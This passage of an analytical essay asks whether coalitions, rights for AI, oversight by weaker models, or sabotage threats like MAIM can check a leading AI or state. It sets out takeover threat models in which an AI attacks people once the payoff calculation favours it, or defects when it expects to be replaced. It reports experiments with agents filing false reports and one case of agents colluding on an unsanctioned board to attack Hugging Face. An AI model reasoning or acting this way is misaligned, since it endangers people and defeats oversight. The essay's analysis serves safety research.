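| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71 percent, by ownership, at the end of 2025 |
| Google alone | About 25 percent, by ownership |
| OpenAI | 10 to 15 percent, by use |

The American share is growing, and it accounted for 78 percent of worldwide acquisitions in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips but a smaller share of the computing power, because its chips are weaker. A large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

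The United States therefore has well over half of the world's computing power, but it is not a single agent. Competing companies own most of the chips, and the government would have to take control of those chips to use them together. No company comes close to half. Computing power is also only one kind of strength. China has nuclear weapons, and an American lead in AI would not neutralize them unless it helped the United States find, disable or intercept them.

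### What a leading AI still needs from others

A boycott can restrain even an agent stronger than everyone else combined, if that agent depends on the others. At present, anyone who runs a leading AI needs other people's chips, electricity, labor and legal permission.

One Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in AI data centers, and the American firm Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for chips exceeds supply. A supplier that refused one customer could therefore sell to another at little cost, which makes chips unusually easy to withhold.

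An embargo on new chips would also work quickly while the industry is growing this fast. Suppose a leader has 40 percent of all computing power and can buy no more, while everyone else's triples in a year. The leader's share would fall to 18 percent even if all its chips kept working. It could make up part of the difference with better software.

Companies that rent their computers are even more exposed. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on large cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, and a cloud company can cut off a customer much faster than an embargo takes to work. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data center from a competitor, xAI, as part of a deal costing up to $15 billion a year. A leader that owned its data centers would still need new chips. To stop depending on others for them, it would need its own automated chip factories, which would probably take years to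 build because chipmaking relies on specialized machines and materials from several countries.

Electricity is hard to obtain in secret. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. A developer can build its own power plants, but it still needs people to maintain them, though robots could eventually do this, and it needs either fuel or a lot of land for solar panels.

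Staff can discipline those who run an AI company. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Employees could use the same threat against a company that set out to coerce others. But they lose this power as AI takes over their work, because a company whose AI did nearly all the research could let protesting staff leave. METR's *Notes* mention that Anthropic's contributors now add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR infers that AI tools have plausibly more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers.

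### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

Companies also need permission from governments. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order had called for a voluntary framework.

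In mid-2026, the government could control Anthropic's models, which were among the best in the world, without having equally good ones, because it had authority over a company with offices, staff and customers in the United States. But the government was much stronger than the company, so the case is no evidence that a weaker coalition could do the same. Export controls also wouldn't help against a government that had the leading AI itself, and other countries would have to rely on whatever they could withhold from it.

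An AI acting for itself could ignore a legal order, but the people who owned its computers would still have reason to obey. The need for permission could also shrink if a government came to depend on an AI for defense, tax collection and policing, because withdrawing the system would then hurt the government more than the system's owner. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and a state that could not function without them might not be able to wait that long.

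### Giving an AI something to lose

Sanctions work badly against an agent that expects the worst however it behaves. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies this to AI systems that are about as capable as people and have goals of their own. Under today's law, such a system is property. If it shares 40 percent of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The system expects its owner to shut it down or reprogram it anyway, so the threat of further punishment barely deters it.

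Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between people and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can leave the other alone or try to disable it permanently. Both attack, although both would prefer peace. A legal right not to be shut down does not solve the problem, because people cannot credibly promise to honor it as AI systems become more capable, and because it benefits AI systems largely at people's expense.

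One proposal is to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small exchanges, such as computing time in return for a cure for a disease. Both sides would benefit from each exchange, and in the long run these gains could be worth far more than a victory that ended trade.

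A simple calculation shows how far this argument depends on the size of the AI's lead. Suppose all the property in the world is worth 100 units. The AI owns s of them and expects future trade with people to be worth t. It can attack at a cost of k, with a chance q of taking everything, and it loses everything if it fails. Attacking pays when

q × (100 − k) > s + t.

| Situation | Property (s) | Future trade (t) | Cost of attack (k) | Attack pays if the chance of success exceeds |
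|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rights, and the AI expects to be shut down | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 percent |
| Rights, with valuable trade | 20 | 30 | 10 | 56 percent |
| Rights, but people have little to offer | 20 | 5 | 2 | 26 percent |
| Rights, and the AI has become rich | 60 | 5 | 2 | 66 percent |

An AI with no rights has nothing to lose, so it gains from attacking if it has any chance of winning. Rights make it much more cautious, which supports the proposal. If the AI then becomes so capable that it hardly needs people, much of that protection disappears. Wealth restores some of it, because a rich AI has more to lose and less to seize. But an AI with a decisive strategic advantage is almost certain to win. If its chance of winning, q, is 95 percent, it gains from attacking in every row of the table.

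Salib and Goldstein argue that trade may remain valuable for longer than many people expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either research worth 100 or bookkeeping worth 10, and a person can do bookkeeping worth 2 in an hour. The AI is five times as good a bookkeeper, but hiring a person for five hours frees an hour of computing for research, so the AI gains if the wage is below 20 an hour.

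This requires computing to stay scarce. If the AI could add another hour of computing for 5, it would pay a person no more than 1 an hour, which might not be enough to live on. Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than no dealings, not that it is better than seizing what people own, including the land and electricity the AI could use for more computing.

The rights also depend on the balance of strength, because a court can enforce a contract only against someone who can be made to obey. People who saw an AI growing rich would know that they might soon be unable to make it obey, so they would have reason to break their side of the bargain first. The same commitment problem leads states into preventive wars. The proposal therefore suits a world where no AI has a large lead, especially if several AI systems own property under the same courts and have reason to help defend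 those courts.

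## Whether many less capable AI systems can check a superior one

Several weaker AI systems might together restrain a leading AI that none of them could match alone. Some prominent people expect AI systems to police one another. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told TIME in January 2024, "It's my good AI against your bad AI." If a badly behaved system appeared, he added, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as societies have police and armies.

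LeCun had been more specific in a 2016 post that he tagged as not really serious, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun wrote that people could answer a malevolent AI by building a specialized one whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that the specialized AI would win if the two had equal computing power, because the malevolent one would also have to work on taking over the world. He made the same argument without the tag in a 2019 Facebook discussion, reprinted as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, where he wrote that the specialized AI "will win every time".

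The science-fiction writer David Brin puts more weight on competition. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he wants the most powerful AI systems to have separate identities and to earn memory, processing power or other resources by exposing one another's faults. Systems that grew while behaving well could reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, which would keep the competition fair. He compares this to markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, where rivals catch one another's errors. Brin expects some systems to cheat, and in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) he calls for enough kinds of AI "to check on each other and hold each other accountable".

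Neither LeCun nor Brin quite claims that weak systems can stop a much stronger one. LeCun's police AIs are smarter than the offender, or at least have as much computing power, and Brin's rule about splitting is meant to keep any system from getting far ahead. LeCun's specialist could be less capable overall and still be better at its one job, as a cheap chess computer is. But destroying a rogue AI would involve many jobs, since the specialist would have to find its opponent, work out what it was planning and follow it into hacking, biology or politics.

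### Bengio's objections

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio doubts that a majority of good AI systems would reliably defeat a rogue minority. He argues that the result depends on the balance between attack and defense, and that the attacker can choose the weapon. The most likely choice is a biological weapon, because an AI could develop it in secret and release it all at once, and the disease would spread while the defenders looked for a cure. Armies seldom use such weapons, mainly because they could infect their own side, but that risk wouldn't deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

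*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a more general form of this problem, in which defenders have to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one success. Suppose the defenders have a 99 percent chance of holding each of 100 weak points. If these chances are independent, an attacker that tries them all has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least one. To cut that to 5 percent, the defenders would need a 99.95 percent chance of holding each point.

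Defenders have an advantage when an attack must succeed at several stages in a row. If a plan has five stages and the other systems have an even chance of stopping it at each, it succeeds only about 3 percent of the time. Secretly taking over a government probably requires many stages, but releasing a pathogen may require few, which is one reason Bengio's example is worrying.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio agrees that many diverse and safe AI systems "of comparable intelligence" should help to counter a rogue one, and even suggests that an international organization build a safe superhuman AI for this purpose. He worries more that someone will find a better algorithm that suddenly makes one system far more intelligent than the rest. Bengio notes that many weak people can balance a few powerful ones, but that people mostly have similar levels of intellect. He and LeCun therefore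 disagree largely about how far greater numbers can make up for lower intelligence.

### How abilities add up

Whether many less capable systems can check a superior one depends on the type of contest. The table compares three rules for combining the abilities of n systems, each of quality q.

| Rule | Strength of the group | Systems of quality 1 needed to match one of quality 9 | To match one of quality 100 |
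|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | q × n | 9 | 100 |
| Lanchester's square law | q × n² | 3 | 10 |
| The best single system decides | q | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The capabilities of many AI systems can simply be added together when they can divide the work among themselves, as when searching computer records for signs of an intrusion. Nine systems can match one that searches nine times as fast as each of them, so having more systems can fully make up for each being less capable.

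In some fights, numbers count for more than that. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester considered two forces, A and B, in which every unit can fire at any enemy. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of its opponents:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA,

where a and b measure how effective each side's units are. It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the fight, so the side with the larger quality times number squared wins. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to deal with.

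A coalition gets little benefit from the square law if its members join the fight one at a time. Suppose 300 ordinary units face 100 that are each nine times as effective. Under the square law the two sides are evenly matched, since 1 × 300² and 9 × 100² are both 90,000. But if the 300 arrive in three separate groups of 100, the superior force destroys the first group and still has about 94 units. It has about 88 after the second and 82 after the third, so it destroys the whole coalition and loses only 18 units.

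LeCun's point about divided effort also looks stronger under this law. Suppose a rogue AI and a defender each have 100 units of computing power, and the rogue spends 40 of its units on taking over the world, leaving 60 to fight the defender. If strength adds up, the defender can match a rogue that uses each unit up to 1.7 times as effectively. Under the square law, it can match one that is up to 2.8 times as effective per unit.

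Real battles fit the square law only loosely. J. H. Engel found in 1954 that it closely reproduced American losses on Iwo Jima, but he had no daily record of Japanese strength to compare with the equations. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested several versions of Lanchester's equations on detailed data from the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well or did consistently better than the others. Soldiers take cover and run out of ammunition, and many can't reach the enemy at any given moment. AI systems might depart from the equations in other ways. For example, if either side could restore its losses from backup copies, its force would not shrink as Lanchester assumed.

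The weaker systems also may not outnumber the superior AI, because it can run many copies of itself. If every copy of every system needs the same amount of computing power and the rivals control 80 percent of the total, their copies outnumber the leader's four to one. This would offset a fourfold advantage in quality under simple addition and a sixteenfold advantage under the square law. In the earlier example, a six-month lead made the leader's system 4 times as capable as its rivals with slower progress and 64 times as capable with faster progress. If quality is proportional to capability, the rivals could at least match the leader under both rules with slower progress, but under neither with faster progress.

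### Problems that only the best system can solve

Adding weaker systems helps least when success depends on an idea that only the best system can have. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a four-month online game against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move on a public forum, with advice from strong young players, and then voted. The group played far better than most of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won.

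Discovering a new weapon or a flaw in important software can be a contest of this kind. Suppose the superior AI has a 50 percent chance of finding a particular flaw within a year, and each weaker system has a 1 percent chance. If the weaker systems search independently, 69 of them together have as good a chance as the superior one. But copies of the same model tend to miss the same flaws. If 90 percent of such flaws are beyond that model's ability, no number of copies will find more than 10 percent of them.

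Noticing that another system is plotting something may be easier than devising the plot. If 20 different systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. This is the best case for Brin's proposal, because one suspicious rival is enough to raise the alarm. But if all 20 systems share the same blind spots, the chance falls toward 10 percent, so Brin is right to care about variety as well as numbers. Somebody also has to be strong enough to act on the alarm.

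### Taylor's theorem

A majority may be able to protect its position without being cleverer than the minority if it can copy what the minority does. Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares always add up to 1. Taylor assumed that the game treats all players alike, so swapping two players' actions also swaps their shares.

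Suppose one coalition has 75 percent of the players and another has 25 percent. The larger coalition can split into three groups, each the size of the smaller coalition, and have each group independently follow the smaller coalition's strategy. Four equal groups are then playing the same way under the same rules, so each expects a quarter of the total, and the larger coalition expects three-quarters. In general, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, for any whole number k above 1.

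A minority has no comparable guarantee. In Taylor's example, everyone picks a number and those who picked the most popular one share a prize. If there are 100 numbers, a majority that secretly agrees on one at random takes at least 99 percent of the prize on average. But Taylor noted that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The copying strategy avoids this problem because each group needs only as much secrecy as the minority has.

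Under the theorem, a coalition with 60 percent of the players can be sure of only half the total, because 60 percent is less than two-thirds. One reader of Taylor's proof pointed out that a majority can even end up with a smaller share than it started with. For example, five players each have $4 and choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the less popular color collects a dollar from each player who chose the other. Two players who agree to choose different colors gain at least a dollar between them, whatever the other three do. Their share of the money rises from 40 percent to at least 45 percent, which leaves the other three with at most 55 percent.

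The larger coalition also has to know the smaller one's strategy and be able to carry it out. Taylor recognized this would be difficult in practice, because the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances. A plan that works for whoever controls a particular port or data center may be useless to everyone else.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied this reasoning to a world with both aligned AI systems, which pursue what people want, and unaligned ones. His premise, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption, is that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence over the future, people with aligned AI and similar resources can do too. The influence they gain would be flexible, meaning they could later use it for whatever they decide they want. Under this assumption, if people and their AI systems started with 99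 percent of all resources, they would keep about 99 percent of the influence.

Christiano was not certain the assumption would hold. He listed eleven ways it could fail, and other researchers have developed several of them. For example, aligned systems may be slower or less capable because they have to act cautiously and wait for human approval. If people held 99 percent of all resources and increased them by 20 percent a year, while an unaligned AI increased its 1 percent by 50 percent a year, the AI would catch up in about 21 years. People may also care less than the AI about the distant future, but this could do less harm if it caused only a one-time loss. If people spent a tenth of their resources at the start on things that brought no lasting influence, their share would fall only from 99 to 98.9 percent.

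People are also easier to harm than software. An unaligned AI could threaten a pandemic, a famine or damage to the atmosphere, and people could not make the same threat back. The assumption that the total is fixed fails in such contests, because both sides can end up with less. The side that minds destruction less has an advantage that the other cannot copy without changing what it cares about. An AI might also persuade people to hand over their resources, while nothing they said would change its goals.

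Wei Dai objected that an AI which defers to people will repeat their mistakes. If people have to understand a plan before they approve it, they cannot copy one that is too complicated for them. Christiano answers that an aligned AI should act on what people would want after careful reflection, with help from other AI systems. That would allow more complicated plans, but people would have to trust the AI's judgment about what they would want. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists a lack of human trust among the reasons good AI systems may fail to stop bad ones.

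A large gap in capability undermines the strategy-stealing assumption most directly, since weaker systems cannot copy a strategy they are unable to understand or carry out. They may also discover the strategy too late to copy it, because if the superior AI strikes first, the others learn its plan only when they are attacked. Strategy-stealing therefore offers the most reassurance when the minority has about equally good AI but too few resources, and very little when one system is far ahead.

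Some critics think these failures are so common that the assumption is useless. Others find it helpful for finding weaknesses, because a majority can try to remove some of them. The majority could store food, build better defenses against disease, or require human approval only for the most dangerous decisions.

### Experiments with AI agents

Language models can already act out small versions of these contests. Ye and Steinhardt ran 15-round competitions in which agents could report one another to the platform, and half of the agents were "bad". The researchers made some of the bad agents by training copies of a model on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the competitions. These agents broke the rules more often than the others, and nobody had taught them to file false reports. A few tried to threaten competitors or recruit other agents to report them.

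The bad agents' reports were mostly accurate in the fishery. Overfishing by others reduced their own catch, so they had a selfish reason to report it. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they benefited from removing any competitor, whether or not it had broken a rule. This supports a limited version of Brin's idea, that rivals tend to expose violations honestly when the violations hurt them.

Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports. The scores below are for the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code. A higher score means the platform removed more bad agents for a given number of good agents removed by mistake. A score of 1 means it did no better than removing agents at random.

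| What the platform does with a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the accused agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checks it, and removes the reporter if it is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weighs it by the reporter's past accuracy | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Does the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

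Removing false reporters did worse than chance among the chatbots because it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes. But it worked best against other agents that the researchers had explicitly told to abuse the reporting system. Growing penalties were the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

Under this rule, an agent that has made v true reports and f false ones has a reliability of

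(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how severe the penalties are. A new agent starts at 0.67. With k at 3, an agent that has made five true and five false reports falls to 0.13. If each false report counted only as much as a true one, its reliability would still be 0.54. The platform checks an accusation once the reliability of the agents making it adds up to two-thirds. Two agents at 0.54 can trigger a check, but it takes six at 0.13. An agent can therefore no longer buy credibility for its lies by mixing them with the truth.

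The good and bad agents ran on the same model, so the experiments did not test whether many weak systems can check a strong one. But the model that checked the reports was less than one percent the size of the agents' model, and its checks still helped in nearly every setting. This is modest evidence that a weaker system can help police stronger ones. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to fool the checker, which a superior AI would have strong reason to do. Growing penalties also work only against repeated offenses, and a superior AI might need to break the rules only once.

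Another experiment, by Joshua Engels and colleagues in 2025, did match weaker models against stronger ones, in four games where one model tries to oversee another. They measured general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91 percent. At that gap, they estimated that oversight by the weaker model would succeed 52 percent of the time in a debate but only 9 to 14 percent in the other three games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in computer code. The weaker side may have done better in the debate because an honest debater can point out an opponent's errors. None of the games pitted a large group of weaker models against one stronger model, so they cannot show how much numbers would have helped.

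### Whether the AI systems would side with each other

All of these arguments assume that the weaker systems will side with the people who built them. In the 2019 discussion, the neuroscientist Tony Zador suggested building well-armed "protector robots" to stop other robots from killing people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this idea terrifying. Bengio's summary of the debate suggests the reason is that the protectors could also have the wrong goals, and they would already be armed.

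A weaker AI might join a superior one for the same reasons that states bandwagon. Suppose it expects a benefit of 5 from serving people, and the superior AI promises it 12 for help in taking over. If it sees a 60 percent chance that the takeover will succeed and a 50 percent chance that the superior AI will keep its word, the promise is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 12 = 3.6, so the weaker AI does better to stay loyal. But if it expects people to replace it soon, serving them might be worth only 1, and it would do better to join. Giving AI systems something to lose, as Salib and Goldstein propose, could therefore make the weaker ones more dependable allies.

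There is some evidence that AI agents will act together without permission. METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. All of the agents belonged to one company, so this is weaker evidence of what systems from rival developers would do. Brin wants AI systems to be separate individuals partly to prevent this kind of cooperation, but concedes that keeping them separate may be difficult.

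People could try to break up such a conspiracy by rewarding whichever member reports it first. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has offered full immunity to the first company that reports a price-fixing cartel, if it meets certain conditions. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Each member has to worry that another will confess first, and this worry grows with the number of members. Copies of a single AI model may be harder to divide, because an argument that persuades one to keep quiet will probably persuade the rest.

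## Threatening to sabotage the leading AI project before it pulls away

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel's government feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs, and that attacking it once it was running would spread radioactive fallout. Iraq then began a much larger weapons program in secret. Historians still disagree about whether the raid slowed or sped up Iraq's progress toward a bomb.

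A leading AI project could present its rivals with a similar choice. In the earlier example, the leader's resources doubled every three months, and its rivals had nine months before it outweighed them all. Some strategists therefore want to threaten the project itself while it is still vulnerable.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the best-known version of this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of one could endanger them all. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they will try to disable the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none may dare to bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

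States would watch one another's AI projects, at first mainly through spying. They would warn a rival whose project looked threatening. If the project continued, they would escalate from covert interference to open attacks on its facilities, and eventually to threats against things unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival several chances to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as the default because states can spy and sabotage without a treaty. But they think it needs upkeep, such as talks about what would provoke an attack, data centers built far from cities, inspections, and perhaps off-switches that several states control jointly. They reject an American crash program to monopolize superintelligence, since China would notice it and respond before it succeeded.

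A saboteur can be weaker than the leader. For example, a state with 20 of 100 units of resources may be able to disable a data center owned by a state with 60. Sabotage also avoids much of the trouble of forming a coalition, because one sufficiently frightened state can act alone. The deadline for acting becomes the point when the leader can protect its project, whether or not the leader holds half of all resources by then.

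### How the plan differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Both kinds of deterrence depend on four conditions but meet them very differently.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Threats against AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see the violation | A nuclear attack is hard to miss, despite some false alarms | Outsiders have to infer progress inside a computer |
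| They can still do enough damage | Their own weapons have to survive | The leader's project has to stay exposed |
| Both sides know where the line is | Nuclear use, or an attack on vital interests | Nobody has agreed on a line |
| They prefer the risk of war to the alternative | The attack has already come | The attack might never come |

The analogy fails most clearly on the second condition. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able to disable the other's AI project with a first strike. So although hiding missile submarines makes nuclear deterrence more stable, fortifying data centers undermines MAIM, and rivals may treat the construction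 as a provocation.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that the two differ. They say that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, so critics should not judge it by how reliably a victim could hit back or identify its attacker. An earlier TIME op-ed promoting the plan, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, had warned, though, that rival projects "will provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That precedent is not reassuring, because the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and was at war with Iran eight months later.

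### Seeing progress in time

Satellites can photograph data centers, and officials can count chip shipments, but neither shows how good the software is. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed much less hardware than leading American models.

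States can also mistake harmless projects for dangerous ones. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. If spies flag 90 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones, and 10 projects out of 200 are dangerous, they will flag 9 dangerous projects and 19 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms will be false. Better spying would help, but it would also let states steal the secrets they need to catch up. A state that expects to be watched also has reason to plant false information.

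Dispersed computing would make this harder. A dozen or more American laboratories are developing advanced models, often at several sites each, and better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given level of capability. If that requirement fell by two-thirds every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects still need data centers too large and hot to hide easily, and that most laboratories guard their information poorly. They add that bad intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is fair, since frightened states might attack even without a doctrine. But a doctrine of preparing such attacks makes it easier for governments to act on a false alarm.

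### Where to draw the line

The line that Hendrycks and his coauthors emphasize is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and design their successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. AI systems that write ordinary software can also do AI research, so a developer could switch from permitted to forbidden work very quickly. It could also approach the line gradually. If AI did 60 percent of a laboratory's research one year and 70 percent the next, no single step would look like a reason for war.

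Abecassis also finds the argument for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspectors, but without inspectors a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten something it can already see, such as other data centers or assets unrelated to AI, but that looks much more like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis notes that others think it could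 happen too fast for rivals to identify it and react.

MIRI proposes instead to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Inspectors can count factories and chips much more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But everyone would give up some benefits of advanced AI, and a limit on chips would have to tighten as algorithms improved.

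### Whether sabotage would do more than cause delay

Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and it is hard to disable computers in many places at once. Abecassis says that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. He adds that in the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

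Delaying a fast-growing leader may achieve little. If sabotage after six months destroyed half the resources of the leader that would outweigh its rivals after nine months, it would still outweigh them after thirteen and a half. To keep it below half of all resources, the rivals would have to destroy half of its resources again every four and a half months.

Even effective sabotage may not deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 to the leader, the project costs 5, and sabotage stops it 80 percent of the time. Trying is still worth

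0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15.

Sabotage alone would deter this leader only if it worked more than 95 percent of the time. At 80 percent, disabling the state's computers would not be enough, and the rivals would have to impose a further penalty of about 19 on the state whenever they stopped the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the leader continues. The leader has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, it may choose less dangerous methods, and others can infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. These effects could give others more time, but they do not show that a determined leader would stop.

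### The pressure to strike first

Whether a rival should attack depends on how likely it thinks domination is. Let q be the chance that the project would lead to domination, D the loss from being dominated, and s the chance that sabotage stops the project. Let w be the chance that sabotage starts a war, and W the loss from that war. Attacking is better than waiting when

wW + (1 − w)(1 − s)qD < qD.

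Suppose domination would take 80 of a rival's 100 units, war would take all 100, and sabotage works 60 percent of the time.

| Chance that the project leads to domination (q) | Highest risk of war worth accepting (w) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 percent |
| 50 percent | 29 percent |
| 90 percent | 61 percent |

Two governments with the same evidence could easily disagree about whether q is 10 or 50 percent, and the more frightened one decides whether there is an attack. Arnold describes how fear could reinforce itself. Each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to success, so each considers attacking first. The leader also has reason to hurry, because a superintelligence might be able to block any attack.

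This spiral may be weaker than Arnold suggests. A rival whose data centers are disabled normally still has its missiles and hackers, and can use them to attack the data centers of whoever struck first. An attacker would gain much more from striking first if the rival relied on AI to run its defenses and cyber forces, which becomes more likely as AI improves.

### Slower transitions and better protection

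Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment would let one state disarm the rest. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI research, and protect its own society and data centers against attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), by two other RAND researchers, also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

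These strategies conflict with MAIM, because Mazarr wants states to disperse and fortify the same facilities that MAIM needs them to leave exposed. The choice between them depends largely on how suddenly a lead could become decisive. Peter Wildeford, who criticizes MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney note that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage.

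Gradual progress would give governments fewer reasons to panic, but it would not by itself keep a leader below the majority threshold. The leader in the nine-month example crossed it without a sudden jump. If its rivals had followed Mazarr's advice, they would depend on having kept pace, because they could no longer easily disable a well-protected project.

### Shared projects and deterrence by several states

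Another way to prevent a decisive lead is to develop the most advanced AI jointly. A 2026 proposal combines this with a multi-state version of MAIM. An international body would move most of the world's advanced computing to a few closely monitored sites, develop safe systems there and share them with its members. About 30 percent of the members, acting together, could switch the computers off even if the body objected. As a last resort, a state with the means could attack the sites, which would be far from cities.

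The low voting threshold is meant to stop a majority from protecting a dangerous project, but it also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose ten members judge independently, each with a 60 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous project and a 20 percent chance of objecting to a harmless one.

| Members needed to switch a project off | Chance of stopping a dangerous project | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
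|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9 percent | 89 percent |
| 3 | 99 percent | 32 percent |
| 6 | 63 percent | 0.6 percent |

Letting three of ten members stop a project is reasonable if stopping a harmless one does little damage and the members can restart it. It would be a poor rule for missile strikes, which the proposal lets any single state order. That brings back the problem that the most frightened state decides.

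Joining a shared AI project would also require the leader to give up its lead, and the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. In 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs, it proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear work, with penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed. A shared AI project faces the same dispute over who gives up what first, with less time to settle it.

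The 2026 proposal suggests that France, Britain and other European states start without the leading AI powers and warn that they might eventually use force. These European states have little chance of dominating AI, which makes their motives easier to trust. But Britain and France would be threatening the United States, their most powerful ally, which might not believe they would risk war with it.

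### What governments have done

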